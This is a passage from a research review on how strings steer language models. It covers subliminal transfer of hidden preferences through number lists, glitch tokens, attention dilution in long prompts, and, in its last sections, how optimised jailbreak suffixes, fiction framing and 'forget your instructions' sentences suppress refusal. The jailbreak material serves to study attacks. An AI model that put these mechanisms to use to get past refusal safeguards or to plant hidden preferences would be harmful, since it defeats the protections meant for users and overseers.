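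In this check, which the researchers call plug-in evaluation, they replace the token with the model's description of it and measure whether the behaviour returns. Across seven behaviours, the trained tokens produced on average 92% of the intended change, longer descriptions 83% and the first synonym only 25%. For a token that made the model use the word "like" more often, the synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and they had almost no effect. The token's vector had started as that of "single", so the model was probably describing the starting point and not what the token was trained to do.

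### Numbers that carry a preference

When a model told to love cats generates lists of numbers, the lists carry a trace of that instruction. Another copy of the model trained on them can pick up the preference, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training, 2.9% after training on numbers from an unbiased copy, and 91.1% after training on numbers from the cat-loving copy. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect for several animals in the same model, with some differences in the size of the effect.

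Neither readers nor language models seem able to detect the preference in the numbers. Hu and colleagues showed GPT-5.4-mini examples and had it propose instructions that might explain them, but it never named the right animal in 20 attempts. Their token-by-token search, similar to those that produce optimised suffixes, found gibberish instructions that made the numbers easier to predict. With these instructions, the model named the animal as its favourite only 7% of the time, compared with 98% under the original instruction. Two prompts can therefore have similar effects on one task without having the same meaning.

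Part of the signal is simply how often each number occurs, which a person could find by counting but not by reading the lists. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports training models on artificial lists that matched the originals only in these frequencies. This preserved much of the effect in Pythia, but less of it in OLMo.

The effect varies between models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four when the preference came from an instruction. The results are good evidence that tokens can carry information people do not notice. But the effect comes from training on thousands of lists of numbers, so the experiments do not show that a short list in a prompt would steer a model.

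Hu and colleagues also found that training can give meaningless tokens a function. They added 16 random tokens or emoji to the system prompt during both training on the numbers and testing. The preference became stronger, and it appeared in two Llama models that had hardly picked it up before. The researchers suggest that training stores the preference in the model's representation of text that appears in every prompt, and that the extra tokens provide more room for it. If so, a token that has no effect before training may influence the model's behaviour afterwards.

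### Tokens that models have hardly seen

Some tokens disrupt a model's behaviour without having acquired any clear meaning. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat single tokens from its vocabulary. It could not repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" and wrote "distribute" instead. Other tokens produced evasions, insults or unrelated words. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that these glitch tokens came from web pages that were used to build the vocabulary but were largely missing from the training text, so the model never properly learned them. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes later research that supports this explanation.

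Glitch tokens weaken the argument that a string must mean something to a model if it steers the model. Training has hardly changed these tokens' vectors, so they are more likely to disrupt the model's processing than to carry a meaning it has learned. This may also partly explain why optimised prompts work. Melamed and colleagues found that such prompts use tokens that are rarer in the training data than those in natural prompts, and suggest that poorly trained tokens may give the search a stronger signal.

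Informal tests of OpenAI's o3 offer some evidence against this view. In its written reasoning, o3 sometimes uses words such as "disclaim" and "marinade" in odd places. One user put these words into a request for a sudoku and reported that o3 ignored them but commented on other random words. When another user tried those other words, o3 picked up on only one. Neither user tried many prompts, and the visible reasoning may have been only a summary, so this evidence is anecdotal.

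### Can the view be wrong?

The idea that a string can have a meaning people cannot read makes the Bayesian theory even harder to refute. A defender can call any gibberish meaningful once it has steered a model, so no experiment could contradict the claim that only meaningful tokens steer models.

Judging meaning after the fact has the same weakness. *Evil twins are not that evil* reports that its four authors marked the tokens that seemed important in each prompt. Those tokens had a median of 2 harmless replacements, compared with 15 for the others, so the judgements were fairly good. But the authors had already seen the continuation. A stricter test would ask people to mark the tokens, or guess the continuation, from the prompt alone.

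One solution is to predict which strings will steer a model before seeing any output. Land and Bartolo (2024) did something close to this for glitch tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. A token that rarely appears in training tends to keep a small input vector, because few examples adjust it. They used the size of these vectors to rank the vocabulary of OLMo, whose training data is public, and then tested whether the model could repeat each token. It failed on 191 of 49,575 tokens, and 175 of these were among the 993 that the ranking had flagged. A flagged token was more than 500 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one. Most flagged tokens still passed, and the ranking predicts only that the model will mishandle a token, not what it will do instead. *GlitchProber* (2024) finds such tokens from unusual activity inside the model, but it does not predict what the model will do with them either.

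Other information inside a model can be even less closely tied to behaviour. Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers that told optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, using only the model's activations. But switching off the most distinctive activations affected both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers. The classifiers had learned to recognise a prompt's origin rather than its effect. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) examined the parameters of the models they had trained and could identify the hidden preference of nearly every one. However, some of these preferences never appeared in images generated using the models, so an association can exist inside a model without affecting a particular kind of output.

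A proper test of this view for steering strings would start with many strings of equal length, most of them not chosen for their effect. A researcher would score each string from its token vectors or the model's early layers, record which strings should steer the model and in what direction, and only then look at the outputs. The scores could not use activations from the last layer, because those already determine the next token. If strings with low scores steered the model as often as strings with high ones, that would count against the view. None of these studies made such a prediction for whole strings.

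Until someone does, plug-in evaluation is a useful weaker test, because a proposed meaning can fail it. "Lack" passed on two models, and "solitary" failed. Replacing keywords is another such test, and it gave modest evidence that meaning changes predictably.

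## Whether added length does harm by itself

Many researchers hold that lengthening a prompt with irrelevant text is harmful in itself, because the added tokens take attention away from the evidence, the part of the prompt that the answer depends on. The views described so far predict instead that such text makes no difference, does harm mainly when it resembles the needed facts, or even helps.

### How much attention the evidence keeps

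A function called softmax turns an attention head's scores into weights. If the evidence is one token with score *s*, and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the evidence's attention share is

*a* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ))

If there are *n* filler tokens and each scores *g* below the evidence, this becomes

*a* = 1 / (1 + *n* · exp(−*g*))

With a gap of 10, each filler token adds 0.000045 to the denominator. A thousand of them leave the evidence with about 96% of the weight, and 32,000 leave it with about 41%. A single rival with the same score as the evidence leaves it with 50%, the same effect as about 22,000 filler tokens. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the gap.

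| Score gap | 1,000 filler tokens | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29% | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 96% | 41% | 2.2% |
| 15 | nearly 100% | 99% | 77% |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores in two Gemma models as they processed about 4,000 tokens of code. The difference averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger, but reached 14.8 and 32.7 respectively. An average head would therefore lose its focus on one token well before the filler reached 32,000 tokens, while that much filler would barely affect the sharpest heads.

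Real filler tokens do not all score the same. Suppose that one in every thousand of the 32,000 tokens scores only 3 below the evidence. Those 32 tokens receive more weight than all the other filler combined, and the evidence's share drops from 41% to 25%. Longer text offers more chances for an accidental resemblance, so the effects of length and competition are hard to separate completely.

### The dispersion theorem and a reply to it

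Veličković and colleagues proved that attention must eventually spread out as a prompt gets longer. If a head's scores never differ by more than δ, no token among *n* can have a share of the attention above exp(δ)/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. They also proved that a single δ holds for prompts of every length. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter its first layer lie within a bounded region. Attention only averages vectors, and the other parts of a layer are continuous functions, so the vectors and the scores stay bounded in every later layer.

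The theorem describes a limit that may be approached only at very long lengths. If 32.7 were the largest possible difference for Gemma's sharpest head, the bound would allow that head to put all its weight on one token at any length below about 160 trillion tokens. The proof that spreading causes wrong answers also requires the evidence's share of the weight to fall below the precision of the computer's arithmetic. With a δ of 10 and a precision of one part in a thousand, that takes about 22 million tokens.

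In an accompanying experiment, a small model with one attention head learned to name the class of the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing. However, the items' sizes were random numbers between 0 and 1, so a larger set also had many more items almost as large as the largest competing with it.

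A small attention share need not change the result. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) had already made this point in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, about a task in which a model must remember one bit and ignore everything after it. Training can make irrelevant tokens contribute nothing to the average that a head computes. In the worked example, the output would then point in the right direction but have only 41% of its proper size. A normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard size, can undo the shrinkage. This works only if the number of relevant tokens does not grow with the prompt.

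In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of normalising the output of attention in small transformers that had to work out which tokens were missing from a sequence. In their simplest model, the margin between right and wrong tokens shrinks in proportion to the length of the input. Normalising the output helped their models handle inputs longer than those in training. A common transformer design normalises the input to attention instead, so this result does not show that existing language models escape the problem.

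In at least one trained model, the effects of irrelevant text did not cancel out. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a query. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output's size barely changed, so other documents had replaced the right one's contribution.

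Gollapudi and colleagues then changed the attention calculation. By the formula above, the gap must grow with the logarithm of the length to keep the evidence's share constant, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) also derives. The researchers therefore multiplied the scores by a factor that grew with the logarithm of the number of documents, and restricted some layers to part of the collection. On one dataset, the model's success rate at a million tokens rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. This is fairly direct evidence that diluted attention caused many of the failures. But the collection included 24 documents per query that the researchers had chosen for their resemblance to the right one, so the experiment does not show that neutral text would cause the same drop in performance.

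### Problems that a model can recite but not solve

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate finding the evidence from using it. They took short problems, put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between with Paul Graham essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, but its accuracy in answering the questions was still 24.2% lower than with the short prompts.

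Exact recitation shows that the model can find the text when copying it. While copying, it needs only one token at a time and has the preceding words as a guide. Answering a question may require several facts at once, so the model could fail to find them even though it can recite them. One of the paper's examples is hard to explain this way. After 25,000 spaces, a model wrote that x2 equals 100, then declined to calculate x2 + 46 on the grounds that it did not have the value of x2. It had already found and written the value but failed to use it.

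Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, the performance of Llama and Mistral 7B, another open model, still fell by at least 7% on every task. Llama's fell by 48% on the simplest task, which was to add three of 50 listed numbers. When the whitespace came first and the evidence came right before the question, performance still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

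In the last version, the researchers masked the filler so that no other token could attend to it, but still counted it when numbering the positions. The model could therefore attend to the same text as in the short prompt, but with a large gap in the position numbers. The table gives the accuracy without filler, in percent, and the change with 30,000 masked tokens, in percentage points.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Change | Mistral, no filler | Change |
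|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

The masked tokens receive no attention weight, so diluted attention cannot explain these losses. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance.

The commercial models in the study mostly lost fewer points. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. Claude's MMLU score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. At every length, the paper also lists the same Claude score for two tasks, which suggests a copying error.

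As a remedy, Du and colleagues also asked the model to recite the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The gain confirms that the model could find the evidence, but because the new prompt removes both the essays and the added length, the gain does not show which of them had lowered accuracy.

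### Neutral text and rival statements

Liu tested only retrieval, using five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu surrounded this sentence with either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or similar statements about codes, while keeping the prompt length and the position of the evidence fixed.

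With neutral filler, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 up to 32,000 tokens. Three other models behaved the same way up to 4,000 tokens, the longest prompt length for which Liu reports results for all of them. OLMo-2-1B was the exception. The probability it gave the right code fell by more than 40% at 2,048 tokens, although its accuracy was still 0.91. When statements about codes replaced the neutral filler, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

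This drop is less surprising than it looks, because Liu drew the subjects of the added statements at random from 51 nouns, so some of the statements gave a different code for the river. A prompt of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average. Nothing marked the original statement as the true one, so a person could only have guessed the answer. The contradictory statements therefore fail the human test for irrelevance.

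Statements about other nouns are a fairer test of irrelevant text, and they did little harm. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without any contradiction and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Liu could not measure the effect of similar statements alone in longer prompts, because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction.

Liu also chose, for each model, the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt, and measured the share of their attention that went to the evidence in every other prompt. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss of log-probability, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in the short prompt,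 and then rose steeply. A model may therefore tolerate a large drop in attention to the evidence before its answers change.

The main comparison covers only lengths from 512 to 2,048 tokens, a range so narrow that length was unlikely to explain much of the variance. The pattern was similar, though, between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens in the two models Liu tested at those lengths. In prompts without contradictions, the attention share explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, so most of its predictive power comes from prompts that also contained a statement contradicting the evidence. Liu also notes that the result is predictive, not causal, because the experiment measured attention without changing it.

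### Are whitespace and masking neutral?

Liu repeated the masking experiment and again found that MMLU accuracy fell, by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens in two models. But in retrieval, masking 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it at all. If length had caused the drop under masking, the visible text should have caused it too.

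Masking leaves the model with a few words, then thousands of unused positions, then a question. No training document looks like that, and the empty gap itself probably disturbs the model. According to *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026), the widely used rotary method of representing position can fail to distinguish neighbouring positions at long range. But distance alone cannot account for the 46 points, because the evidence was equally far from the question when the filler was visible.

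Whitespace has a similar problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU questions without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text added, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of whitespace. Unlike ordinary prose, thousands of spaces in a row are unfamiliar input for a model. They may also shift its activations, as a row of slashes is thought to do.

Neither control therefore isolates length. The essays, which Du and colleagues treated as the strongest distraction, may be a better test because they are ordinary text that does not resemble a school mathematics problem. With essays as filler, Mistral's accuracy on such problems fell from 70.6% to 49.3% after 3,750 tokens and to 35.5% after 26,250. More than half of the loss came from the first seventh of the text, so the presence of any text between the evidence and the question may matter as much as its length.

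In one study, neutral text did almost no harm when a small model had to look up one code. In the other, it did considerable harm when somewhat larger models had to reason. These results can both be true, because looking up a code requires the model to attend to the right place once, while reasoning requires it to do so many times, and a small weakening each time could add up. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

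### Evidence from larger models

Tests on larger models support the finding about retrieval. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B with the text fixed at 20,000 tokens. All three models answered every question correctly when the filler was unrelated, and their accuracy fell most when the filler had the same format as the evidence. In *MUDDLE* (2026), random documents hardly affected OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, while equally long documents on the question's topic lowered its accuracy somewhat.

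For reasoning, the most useful comparison comes from *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which placed school mathematics problems either at the end or in the middle of prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems per condition. When the whole problem came at the end, after tens of thousands of tokens of other solved problems, all nine models scored between 86% and 100%. Even Qwen 2.5-7B, which is about the size of Du and colleagues' open models, scored 94% at 64,000 tokens. These results are evidence against a general harm from length. They also suggest that when scores fell with spaces before the problem, the cause was the spaces rather than the added length.

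When the question was in the middle of the prompt, accuracy depended heavily on the content of the filler. At 64,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5-7B lost 94 points when the filler was solved problems and about 30 when it was neutral prose. Three of the other older models lost no more than 4 points with neutral prose. Across the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, so the models had often answered the wrong question. With 64,000 tokens of solved problems, three of the four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, stayed within 6 points of their accuracy when the question came at the end. The fourth lost 32 points.

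*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested much longer prompts with questions that require reasoning over networks of linked facts. Between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but an 11-point fall is large enough to matter if it is real. The comparison also starts at 200,000 tokens, so it would not detect any loss that occurs at shorter lengths.

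Other results suggest that irrelevant text can still impair reasoning. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a long prompt containing solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy by 16.4 points compared with solving the problem afresh. But the model also had to evaluate those solutions, and the paper leaves open whether the length, the content or this extra task caused the loss. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that surrounding context makes models write shorter reasoning, a possible mechanism that has little to do with finding evidence. One of its conditions used passages of Shakespeare, which are clearly not part of the problem.

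Tests that shorten real prompts give mixed evidence on whether length itself does harm. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that a small fraction of misleading documents causes most of the harm, but also that filtering documents helps mainly because it shortens the prompt. The second finding conflicts with Liu's advice to remove competing statements and not to worry about length. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) shows that such tests are difficult because cutting a prompt indiscriminately removes evidence along with padding. On every benchmark in the study, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, indiscriminate cutting gave different results from cutting only the padding, and sometimes opposite ones.

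### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would use a large open model and ordinary visible text. It would set two tasks on the same evidence, one asking for a single fact and the other requiring the model to combine several. The evidence would stay in the same place relative to the question while the rest of the prompt grew from a few hundred tokens to several hundred thousand. The experiment would need several kinds of neutral text, because one kind might have an effect of its own, as whitespace does. If accuracy on the combined task fell with every kind of text while the model still found single facts easily, then length harms reasoning in a way that the retrieval tests miss.

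The experimenter could then test whether diluted attention is the cause by changing the scores directly. In the worked example, adding about 3.5 to the evidence's score in the prompt with 32,000 filler tokens restores the 96% share of attention it had with 1,000. Subtracting 3.5 in the shorter prompt lowers the share to 41%. If dilution causes the loss, the addition should restore accuracy in the long prompt and the subtraction should reduce it in the short one. If neither happens, the cause is more likely to be the positions or the length of the model's reasoning. Gollapudi and colleagues made the first kind of change for document retrieval, but none of these studies has made both changes while a model solved reasoning problems surrounded by neutral text.

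## How optimised suffixes override refusal

A long document can draw attention away from the evidence because it has so many tokens. An optimised suffix has only about 20, so it can draw attention away from a request only if its tokens get unusually high attention scores. Suppose an attention head scores the harmful word in a request 5 points higher than each of 20 suffix tokens. Ignoring all other tokens, the formula for attention share gives the word 88% of the weight. If the suffix tokens score as high as the word, the word's share drops to about 5%.

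A suffix could also work through its content, by adding information that counts against refusing, as a readable claim that the request is for a novel might. One expression covers both possibilities. Suppose a head's contribution to refusal is

signal = *w* · *h* + (1 − *w*) · *c*

where *h* comes from the request, *c* from the suffix, and *w* is the request's share of the attention. With invented numbers, if the request contributes 10, a random suffix contributes 0 and *w* is 0.8, the signal is 8. Crowding out lowers *w*, and at 0.1 the signal is only 1. A suffix that takes just half of the attention can reach the same value if its own contribution is −8. In the first case, any empty string that drew as much attention would do, while in the second the content matters.

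### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a way to measure such a signal. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations produced by 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

refusal direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

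They calculated this difference in every layer, at each chat template token after the instruction. They then kept the one direction that best controlled refusal on other instructions while changing little else.

Removing the direction from a model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests that it normally refused. Adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions are good evidence that the direction controls refusal, but as Arditi and colleagues point out, it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

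"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested one optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model it studied. The model was given 128 harmful instructions alone, with the optimised suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal signal stayed high with the random suffixes but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the optimised one. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal normally attended to the instruction, but with the optimised suffix, much of their attention moved to the suffix.

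The random strings rule out length as the explanation. But the experiment tested only one suffix on one small model, and it does not show that the shift in attention caused the drop in the signal.

### The path through the template tokens

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested the causes on a much larger scale. They collected 1,200 optimised suffixes for Gemma2-2B and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make almost 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each response from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a successful attack.

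The blocking test used 1,000 successful attacks and stopped one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix, in every layer. When the template tokens between the suffix and the response could not attend to the suffix, the model almost always refused again. Blocking the other paths, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the response, only occasionally restored refusal.

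The first result is unsurprising, because template tokens that cannot attend to the suffix receive information only from a plain harmful request. The more informative finding is that the attack rarely succeeded even though the response tokens could still attend to the suffix.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the template tokens matter only because they make the reply open with agreement, as the persona account of Marks and colleagues suggests. They supplied an agreeing opening themselves and blocked the same path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the previously successful attacks still failed. The suffix therefore does more than produce the opening, and the persona account explains only part of its effect.

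The reverse test used activation patching on 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same harmful instruction, but one attack had failed and the other had succeeded. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made the failed attack succeed in most cases, although its prompt still contained the ineffective suffix. Copying the first few response tokens as well increased the effect slightly. Most of the suffix's effect therefore passes through a few token positions just before the response.

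Neither test separates the effect of the suffix's content from the effect of it drawing attention away from the rest of the prompt. Blocking the suffix removes its content and also returns its share of attention to the rest of the prompt. Patching transfers both effects together.

### Attention capture in six kinds of suffix

Attention weights alone do not measure a suffix's influence, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still add little to the result. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore defined a dominance score. Let *y* be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and *y*_T the part of it that comes from a stretch of text T. The score is

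*D*(T) = ⟨*y*_T, *y*⟩ / ‖*y*‖²

The numerator measures how much T contributes in the direction of the total output, and the denominator scales the scores so that they add up to 1 across all parts of the prompt. For example, suppose the total output is (4, 0), to which the suffix contributes (3.6, 2), the request (0.2, −1) and everything else (0.2, −1). The suffix then has a score of 0.9 and the request 0.05. The suffix's second number doesn't affect its score, because the other contributions cancel it. Attention capture, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking, means that one stretch of text has a far higher score than the others.

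The researchers compared six kinds of suffix, all about 20 tokens long, on the same 30 harmful instructions. They averaged the scores over the upper half of the model's layers.

| Kind of suffix | Example or description | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Unrelated words or characters | Nothing |
| Pointless | A fact about wombats | Nothing |
| Style request | Explain it as if to a five-year-old | Only the style |
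| Harmless command | Begin with a greeting in French | Only the opening |
| Harmful command | A forceful demand to agree and cooperate | Nothing, since the request is still harmful |
| Optimised | 100 strings found by automated search | Nothing, as far as a person can tell |

The optimised suffixes dominated the last template token more than 1.5 times as strongly as the other kinds did, and they reduced the request's own score far more. The suffixes were of similar length, so the number of added tokens cannot explain the difference. The random strings and pointless facts, which are the closest equivalents to a row of dots or a remark about cats, did not capture attention in this way. The optimised suffixes also had unusually high scores when they followed harmless requests, so capture does not depend on a harmful request.

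But attention capture is not the only way to get around refusal. Forceful demands for cooperation, a known type of handwritten jailbreak, scored well below the optimised strings and presumably rely more on their content.

In one example, the request's influence score faded from about the eighth layer onwards, yet the response still addressed the request. This is probably because the score measures influence only at the last template token. The response tokens come later and can attend to the request directly, so the model could lose the signal to refuse but still have the information it needs to address the request.

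### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Each search targeted a single harmful request, but most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 instructions, and the best worked on 20–60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of instructions a suffix works on its universality.

Across 350 of the suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 in layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. This layer was the most predictive on ten instructions, and the result was checked on others to avoid choosing a layer that fitted the test data by chance. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best layer gave a correlation of 0.62. Among prompts that the model refused, suffixes with higher universality still tended to have higher dominance. High dominance is therefore not just a by-product of compliance, and it does not guarantee that an attack succeeds.

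A correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. The 1,200 suffixes are also not all independent, because they came from only 300 searches, with strings from intermediate stages included. Dominance rises as a search proceeds, and universality probably does too, so part of the correlation may come from comparing unfinished strings with finished ones.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied the same question through the refusal direction. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions in each of four open models, then tested every suffix on the other 99 questions. For each combination, they measured how far the suffix moved the activations away from the refusal direction:

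push = ⟨activations without suffix, refusal direction⟩ − ⟨activations with suffix, refusal direction⟩

They also measured how strongly the question alone activated the refusal direction, and how far the suffix moved the activations in all other directions. The table shows their regression results converted to odds ratios. Each number is the factor by which the odds of a successful attack change when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

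| Model | Push away from refusal | Question's own refusal signal | Shift in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 32 | 0.008 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 | 0.84 (not significant) | 1.7 |

The suffix's push away from refusal was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the question's own refusal signal mattered more. But moving a model away from refusal is very close to making it comply. The result shows where a successful suffix has its effect but doesn't explain how, since either crowding out or content could produce such a push.

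If a suffix worked through content that fitted its original question, it should work best on questions with a similar meaning. Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the question they were made for but succeeded on others. These results count against the idea that suffixes work through content specific to one request, though a suffix could still carry a general message, such as an encouragement to agree.

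### Cancelling a rule

*Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model to explain how a suffix could stop a transformer from following a rule. The rules have the form "if P and Q, then R". In an example from the game Minecraft, a player can make wool from a sheep, string from wool, a stick from a log, and a fishing rod from string and a stick. A correct reasoner keeps every known fact, applies every rule whose conditions hold, and adds nothing else.

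They proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out each step of this reasoning, up to a maximum prompt length, by adding up the conclusions of all the rules that apply. A suffix can therefore cancel a rule by acting as another rule with the same condition and the opposite conclusion. If the rule about wool adds 1 to the entry for string, the suffix adds −1. The total is 0, so the model omits string and, as a result, the fishing rod. The −1 corresponds to a negative *c* in the expression for the refusal signal.

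They also proved that, under a mild assumption, some added vector always gets a higher attention score than the rule it targets. The rule then loses influence, which corresponds to a smaller *w*. The theory therefore allows both mechanisms. But its suffixes are vectors of arbitrary numbers, and a real vocabulary may not contain tokens that match them.

To see whether real suffixes behave similarly, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on the crafting task and searched for strings that suppress a chosen rule. The model produced the intended output in only 11–29% of cases. In successful attacks, attention to the rule in the eighth layer fell from at least 0.95 to between 0.08 and 0.32.

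The content of the suffixes mattered too. In another experiment, the researchers searched for suffixes that made the model produce an arbitrary statement. These suffixes looked like gibberish, but on average they contained more than half of the statement's key words. When the researchers replaced those words with "and", the success rate fell from 100% to between 2% and 10%.

Xue and colleagues also tested Llama 3 with rules, such as claiming to know only about regular potatoes when asked about sweet potatoes. They then added a plain sentence telling the model to forget its instructions. Attention to the rule fell in most layers, and in the sixteenth layer it fell from 0.98 to 0.44. The readable instruction presumably works through its meaning, yet it lowers attention to the rule much as an unreadable suffix does. A drop in attention alone therefore doesn't show that a string works by crowding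 out the rule.

The experiment with Llama 3 used only 15 prompts, and Xue and colleagues describe the link between their theory and large models as correlational. The theory also covers only rules written in the prompt, but refusal usually comes from training.

### How much of the request gets through

Arditi and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's representation of harmfulness hardly changed when an optimised suffix followed a harmful request. This suggests that the suffix does not completely crowd out the request. Their own finding, that the refusal signal drops, and the earlier result can both hold if detecting harm and refusing are separate steps.

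*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for such a separation in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features controlled refusal across seven kinds of harm, while others were specific to certain kinds. When the researchers suppressed the harm-specific features, activity in the general refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed random features. Recognising a particular harm therefore seems to feed into a general mechanism for refusing.

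They also tried to make optimised suffixes with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) but found it ineffective on both models, although Ben-Tov and colleagues had used the same search method to obtain working suffixes for those models. The difference might come from how each group ran the search or judged the responses. Many suffixes in the larger collection also worked on only a few percent of instructions, so a smaller trial could easily have missed them.

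Yeo and colleagues instead used readable suffixes that presented the request as fiction or satire. These lowered the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word marking the request as fictional caused much of the drop. Once that word was present, suppressing the features for specific harms had little further effect, which suggests that the word and the suppression act on the same path. However, the researchers added the suffix one token at a time, so the effect attributed to each word depends partly on when it was added. Because these suffixes work through content that people can understand, the results do not show how unreadable ones work.

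*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) covered both readable attacks and optimised suffixes. From about 10,000 attacked prompts, the researchers kept those where the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version. This left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. The attacks suppressed some early-layer attention heads that normally contribute to refusal, but other heads in the middle layers stayed active or became more active.

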